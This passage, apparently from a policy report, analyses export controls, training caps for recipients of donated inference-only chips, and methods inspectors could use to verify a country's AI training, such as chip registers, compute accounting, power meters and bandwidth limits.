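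The allocation counted a GPU the same way whether it was used to train models or to run them. A country that had used its whole allocation and then received inference-only chips outside the scheme could have moved its serving GPUs to training without breaking the limit. The rule also set a threshold for individual models. CSIS says that the rule treated 10²⁶ operations as the frontier and aimed to keep countries in the middle tier at least a generation behind it. Companies needed a licence to export the weights of closed models above the threshold, which would have risen as developers published more capable open models. Neither the allocation nor the threshold set a limit on a country's total training.

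Nobody found out whether countries would have stayed within their allocations. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the Commerce Department began to withdraw the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and told officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster notes that most of it was not formally repealed until the November 2026 rule on remote access.

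The second limit applied to China alone. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against selling chips like the H200 to China with a review of each application. A seller had to show that its total exports of a chip to China would be no more than half its total shipments to American customers, both measured in processing performance and counted from when the chip first went on sale. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

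Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the cap would allow China just under 1 million H200s. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, so China could have bought nearly 20 times the basic allocation that the Diffusion rule had given Poland a year earlier. IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain between 21 and 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales could reduce that to less than seven times. The size of the cap therefore mattered a great deal, but the rule based it on American sales rather than on a judgement about how much training China should do.

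The rule's stated purpose was to keep China's computing power from overtaking America's and to spare American customers from waiting for chips. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security also said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule didn't limit training. One condition restricted where cloud users could send the weights of models they trained on the chips, which implies that the Bureau expected customers to use them for training.

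In practice, China's government set a tighter limit than Washington, which approved sales to ten Chinese companies. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, says that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each by November and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

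This example shows that a recipient may want fewer foreign chips than a donor is willing to supply, and that a limit can be relative. Because China's purchases were tied to American ones, the number could rise without new negotiations. A training cap could follow the donor's own training in the same way.

### What the recipient might object to

A government might object to any foreign limit on its research, even one it doesn't expect to reach. Defenders of the Diffusion rule said that few countries in the middle tier were serious contenders in AI. CSIS replied that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". CSIS expected those countries to look for ways around their dependence on Washington, perhaps by jointly building a modest AI industry or by relying on open models, of which China is the leading supplier.

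The donor can answer that the Diffusion rule was imposed from outside, while a recipient is free to refuse a gift and its conditions. This answer is good if the recipient can buy GPUs elsewhere, but much less convincing if the donor's export controls caused the recipient's GPU shortage, because the donor is then offering relief from a problem it created.

Unequal obligations are harder to defend. When the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion rule, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to the risk-data company Kharon. A cap of 50,000 would cause the same resentment. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 17 times that much computing for research at the end of 2025, and its use was growing fast. A recipient that accepted a fixed cap would therefore fall further behind every month.

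The donor's best option is to accept a cap itself. In a treaty that limits everyone's training, the recipient's cap is part of a common rule, and the inference chips compensate it for having started with less. If the donor won't go that far, it could let the recipient's cap rise in proportion to its own training. This keeps the gap from widening, but it also lets the recipient's training grow whenever the donor's does. If the donor refuses both, it is asking for an open-ended concession in exchange for chips that will be out of date in a few years. India's nuclear agreement did not include such a concession.

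The third objection is dependence on resupply. Chips fail and models become outdated, so a country whose schools and hospitals rely on donated hardware will need more of it. China's behaviour over the H200 suggests that some governments take this seriously enough to turn down useful chips. In December 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks said that China had understood the American strategy and was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing gave some approvals only if companies also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. They add that each extra condition or inspection gives a country another reason to build its own supply, which shortens the time the supplier has any influence.

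This matters more after a trade-in than under a training cap. If all the donated chips stop working, a recipient under a cap still has the 50,000 GPUs that were serving before the gift, so its users lose only what the gift added. After a trade-in, the recipient has only 20,000 GPUs left for serving, and it would have to take 30,000 from training or let most of its original services fail. A recipient worried about being cut off should much prefer the cap.

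The donor could offer a store of spare chips inside the country, a multi-year contract, or the right to choose which model goes on the next batch. Each would reassure the recipient but weaken the threat of halting staged deliveries. The donor has to choose between a recipient that complies because it fears losing its supply and one that has less reason to resent the agreement.

### Would a capped country need inference-only chips?

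Suppose the recipient agrees to cap training at 50,000 GPUs and keeps to it. The donor could then send 40,000 ordinary GPUs instead of inference-only chips, and training would still be 50,000 and serving capacity 90,000. The recipient would probably prefer the GPUs, which can run any model, need no new software and remain useful when a better model comes out. If the donor could be certain that the cap would hold, it would not need to send restricted hardware.

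The restriction matters if the recipient breaks the cap or the agreement expires, but its effect can be small. With 140,000 ordinary GPUs, a recipient that kept serving its original users could train on 90,000. With inference-only chips it could train on 80,000, because the donated chips would free 30,000 of its own GPUs. The restriction therefore reduces the most this recipient could train on by only 10,000 GPUs.

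The reduction equals the part of the gift that can't replace existing serving work, so it is largest for a recipient that serves very little. The developer in Case B uses 5,000 of its 100,000 GPUs for serving and can release 3,000 of them for training. If it broke its cap after receiving 40,000 ordinary GPUs, it could train on 135,000. If it received inference-only chips instead, it could train on 98,000, which is 37,000 fewer. This assumes that the inference-only chips can't generate rollouts for training, and giving such a developer chips with a fixed model would help ensure that.

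Inference-only chips have other advantages under a cap. They may serve more people for the same money and electricity, and inspectors have fewer chips to watch if the donated ones can't train. They also limit the damage if someone steals or resells them. A donor might reasonably give ordinary GPUs to a trusted ally that has accepted a cap, especially if the donor wants the gift to remain useful for many years. For a recipient that might leave the agreement, the choice should depend on how much of its existing inference the new chips could take over. In a country that already serves AI to millions of people, the cap will limit training far more than the chips' design will.

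## Checking a cap on training across a country's chips

In Case A, inspectors who visited the donated chips would find them all serving users, even if the recipient had moved 30,000 of its own GPUs to training in another building. To check a cap of 50,000 training GPUs, inspectors would need to know what all 100,000 of the recipient's own GPUs are doing.

This removes much of the appeal of inference-only chips. Scher and Thiergart hoped that inspectors could leave chips that can't train out of further monitoring, which would make inspections much easier and less intrusive. Inspectors may still be able to ignore the donated chips, but the gift gives them a new reason to monitor the recipient's existing GPUs. The donated chips' traffic records help a little, because they put an upper limit on how much serving work the recipient could have moved off its GPUs, but inspectors can't tell from them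 what those GPUs did afterward.

Inspectors need a list of the country's GPUs, an agreed figure for how many were used for training before the gift, and a way to check how the country uses its GPUs. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible the main methods of checking would be and how long they would take to develop, assuming strong political support.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
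|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Locating chips by signal timing | High | 2–4 years |
| Register of what chips are used for | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Bandwidth limits between groups of chips | High | Under 2 years |

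### Finding the chips

Each operator would register its chips and their locations, and update the register whenever it sold or moved any. Inspectors would look for a random sample of the registered chips and install cameras to check that none left between visits. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because AI data centres are hard to tell from other buildings and several small ones may be able to work together. A search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but all 30,000 GPUs the gift could release in Case A would fit in a smaller site.

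New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to track because there are millions of them and no central record of where they went. A recipient that leaves a GPU off its first declaration may be able to keep it uncounted permanently.

A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Each chip would need a secret key to identify itself. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a capable state, which might extract a key and have another device answer in the chip's place.

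China's imports show how far records can differ from where chips actually are. Nanos and colleagues cite, as part of their evidence for smuggling, the average price of servers that arrive through Indonesia and Malaysia, which is between $350,000 and $450,000. They also believe that the United States, which is trying to keep these chips out of China, is the largest source of re-exported chips. A register compiled from Nvidia's sales records would therefore place many of China's GPUs in other countries, including the United States.

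### Counting by user

Even an accurate list of owners and locations would miss rented GPUs. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in Thailand or Malaysia that they weren't allowed to buy. American export officials had begun listing the countries where this happened separately from those that smugglers moved chips through. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A White House official had accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips and accessing them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

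Nanos and colleagues leave such rentals out of their trade figures. They also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. So a GPU that trains a Chinese model may belong to a Malaysian company or be located in the United States.

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access therefore applies according to who the customer is. Morrison Foerster explains that it covers Chinese companies and any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. According to the official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,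 Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

A training cap that covered rented GPUs would need a similar test, but it would also have to cover sites below the American rule's threshold, which is about 760 H100s for one data centre or a linked group. Forty unconnected sites just under that threshold would hold about 30,000 H100s, as many GPUs as the gift could release in Case A. These sites would be poorly suited to one large training run, but they could run experiments or take over serving from GPUs at home.

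The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social networks, because the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't think they pose the same threat. But a company that moved its recommender system from GPUs in China to rented GPUs in Malaysia could then use the ones in China for training. The exempt rentals would have the same substitution effect as donated chips. A cap on all the company's training, wherever it took place, would cover the GPUs in China.

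Enforcing such a cap abroad would be difficult. Stanciuc points out that American export law developed around the movement of goods, so it was unclear whether officials could police cloud computing. The November rule works mainly by controlling chip shipments. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already providing significant computing power to the companies it covers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A data centre that doesn't expect to buy more American chips has less reason to comply.

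Treaty inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia unless Malaysia had agreed. The donor could instead ask cloud companies to report how many GPU-hours each customer uses, with subsidiaries listed under their ultimate parent. Those reports would have to be frequent, because operators may react quickly to new rules. According to Nanos and colleagues, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips within about two weeks of the new rule.

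### Setting a baseline

The cap of 50,000 is supposed to equal the number of GPUs that were training before the gift, so the recipient has a reason to train more while it negotiates. Suppose it moves 20,000 GPUs from serving to training for a few months before inspectors arrive. The inspectors count 70,000 GPUs in training, and the agreement sets the cap at that level. Once the donated chips are running, the recipient can restore its old service and keep all 70,000 in training. The cap was meant to stop it from adding 30,000 training GPUs, and it has added 20,000 without breaking any rule. The only downside was a few months of worse service for its users.

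If the inspectors rely on the recipient's own account of what its GPUs do, the recipient can overstate its training without moving any GPUs to training. This inflates the baseline and so raises the cap. A dishonest recipient would also understate how many GPUs it owns, to keep the hidden ones outside the cap.

An honest recipient can have a misleading baseline too, because inspectors will find more GPUs in training than usual if they arrive during a large training run and fewer if they arrive between runs. An average over the year before negotiations began would avoid this and leave less room for last-minute changes. The recipient could alter its own job records for that year, but its customers would still have their invoices, which would help show how much serving it had done.

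The inspectors have to collect this evidence before the donated chips are put into use, because afterwards the chatbot's traffic runs on the new chips and the GPUs that used to handle it may be used for something else.

The two sides could also negotiate a number without claiming that it reflects past training. If the donor estimates 55,000 training GPUs when the true figure is 50,000, the mistake allows only 5,000 extra. A donor might reasonably accept that to avoid a long argument over old records.

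### Accounting for GPU-hours

Compute accounting compares the total computing a country declares with the most its chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors verify enough of the declared work to show that too little capacity remains for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the ideal result as accounting for 100% of the computing that took place.

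In Case A, 100,000 GPUs provide 2.4 million GPU-hours a day, and the cap allows the recipient to use 1.2 million for training. Suppose inspectors can account for 97% of the total. The remaining 3% is 72,000 GPU-hours a day, or 3,000 GPUs running around the clock. If the recipient secretly trained on all of them, it would gain a tenth of the 30,000 GPUs that the gift could free for training, or just under a fifth of the more realistic 16,000. The cap would still prevent most of the increase, but 3,000 H100s running for a year at 35% of peak speed could perform about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly one and a half times what GPT-4 took to train.

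The same 3% would make the cap nearly useless in Case B. That developer also has 100,000 GPUs, but the gift adds only 2,400 to training, so the recipient could hide 3,000 GPUs' worth of training, more than the agreement was trying to prevent. To keep the hidden amount below a tenth of the gain, inspectors would have to account for about 99.8% of all GPU-hours. The smaller the gain is relative to the country's total stock of GPUs, the more accurate inspectors need to be.

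One remedy is to count unexplained hours as training. The recipient could then declare only 47,000 training GPUs in Case A, and it would have a good reason to keep better records. This remedy doesn't address GPUs missing from the register, because inspectors can account for every hour of the declared chips and still miss a secret data centre.

Accounting is also harder than the example suggests, because chips that recompute results to save memory do more calculations than a job needs. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator might claim that the extra operations were repeated calculations when it had really used them for something else.

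#### What a power meter can show

Every calculation uses energy, so a power meter outside the data centre's control might reveal undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers this kind of meter alongside re-running part of the declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a perfect power meter would miss if the operator tried to evade detection.

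It is difficult to infer how many calculations a chip has done from the energy it used, because the energy per calculation varies with the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A GPU that does a few energy-intensive calculations can draw as much power as one that does many calculations using less energy each. An operator can therefore reduce the energy its declared work uses and do secret work with the energy it saves, while the total still looks normal.

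Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. This is a cautious upper bound that assumes everything favours the cheater at once, but they also found a schedule that hides at least 0.41 of capacity. Across 100,000 GPUs, that equals the work of at least 41,000 GPUs, more than the gift could release.

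The bound falls a lot, to 0.059, if inspectors can re-run the declared work under the conditions they observed and the operator accepts the tightest restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered. That is 5.9%, or 5,900 GPUs, almost twice the 3% in the example. A power meter could then help to catch a recipient secretly training on all 30,000 released GPUs, but would be little use in Case B. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which inspectors have to check another way.

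### Is the declared serving real?

After the gift, the recipient may say that 50,000 of its GPUs are still serving users, even though the donated chips now handle most of the traffic. Inspectors can test this claim by taking a sample of the questions and answers the GPUs supposedly processed, running the same model on those questions, and comparing the answers.

The sample needn't be large. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that had falsified one record in a thousand. The chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number of checks. If 3% were false, about 106 checks would give the same chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many questions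 the country's GPUs answer.

Until recently, an operator could blame a mismatch on rounding, because different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes much of this excuse by showing that a language model's output can be predicted exactly across four Nvidia chips from different generations, including the A100 and H100, without special changes to the software that runs the model. Inspectors could therefore check an H100's answers on an older GPU and treat any difference as suspicious.

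Checking that the recipient's records are true won't reveal work left out of them. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors keep the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask about a hash, the operator must provide the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to them. Splitters in the optical cables let each side confirm what the other receives, so neither has to trust a chip supplied by the other.

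Such a device wouldn't stop secret training, but it would make it hard to get the trained model out of the data centre. The recipient could try to use the model there, but its answers wouldn't match the ones inspectors got when they re-ran the declared model. Cankaya and colleagues think that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Someone would still have to guard the building against hidden connections, and the method doesn't cover undeclared data centres.

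A correct answer also doesn't prove that the recipient needed 50,000 GPUs to produce it. If an efficient operator could answer the same questions with 20,000, inspectors should ask what the other 30,000 were doing. The recipient could keep those GPUs busy with pointless questions, but then they wouldn't be training. GPUs that generate rollouts for reinforcement learning are harder to classify, because generating rollouts is real inference, so inspectors have to find out where the outputs went.

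All this requires access to models and questions that a government may regard as secret. Scher and Thiergart put re-running one to five years away, largely because both sides would need a data centre they trusted not to leak. They also expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well. Neither needs new technology, and a secret training run on thousands of GPUs would need staff who knew about it.

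### Slowing the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart propose allowing only very slow links between groups of 128 GPUs. This limit avoids many of these questions because inspectors can check it without seeing what the chips compute. They check the cables and switches, and use cameras to see whether anyone changes them.

Scher and Thiergart calculate that groups of GPUs need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth to train Llama 3.1 405B together as to serve it. If they train it in the usual way, each group must send about 810 gigabytes of proposed changes to the weights every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. A group of 128 GPUs running the finished model can process about 40,000 input tokens a second, which is 85 kilobytes per second at 17 bits per token.

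This suits the problem of released GPUs well. In Case A, the recipient could divide the 50,000 GPUs outside its training allowance into about 390 groups with slow links, and leave the other 50,000 connected as they are. It could install the slow links before the donated chips arrived. The restricted GPUs could still serve users, including new ones, but the recipient couldn't efficiently add them to a large training run, even if the donated chips had taken over all their work. Inspectors would mostly check how many GPUs had fast links, which is much easier than checking what each one was computing.

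The main threat is distributed training, which aims to train one model on separate groups of chips with less communication between them. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that such methods could probably reduce the traffic by a factor of about 10,000, to 13 megabytes per second in their example. They therefore suggested a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough to send text but about 100 times too slow for such training. They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the right limit would change as methods improved.

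Serving has also changed, and only about 3% of the text in DeepSeek's average request is now new. A group of GPUs that had to receive the whole text each time would need about 3 megabytes per second to process new tokens at the speed in Scher and Thiergart's example. That is 24 times their suggested limit and about a quarter of what they thought distributed training might need. If the group kept the earlier text in its own memory, 85 kilobytes per second would again be enough. A limit on serving traffic may therefore depend on how the recipient designs its service. Images and video would need even more bandwidth.

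Loading a model is another problem, because Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days at 125 kilobytes per second. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to make sure the recipient didn't use those periods to exchange training data.

Even a perfect bandwidth limit between groups of GPUs would leave each group able to train by itself. At 35% of peak speed, 128 H100s could perform about 3.4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. The 30,000 released GPUs would form about 234 such groups, and each could run its own experiments. The groups could also generate synthetic data and share it, since text passes easily through a slow link. A bandwidth limit is therefore much better at preventing one very large run than at preventing an increase in research.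 To limit research, inspectors would still need to check samples of the restricted GPUs' work.

The limit is also easy to reverse. This makes it more acceptable to a recipient, which can return to normal if the agreement ends. But a government that decided to leave could replace the slow links and start training long before a donor could do anything other than halt deliveries, though the cameras would show the donor that this was happening.
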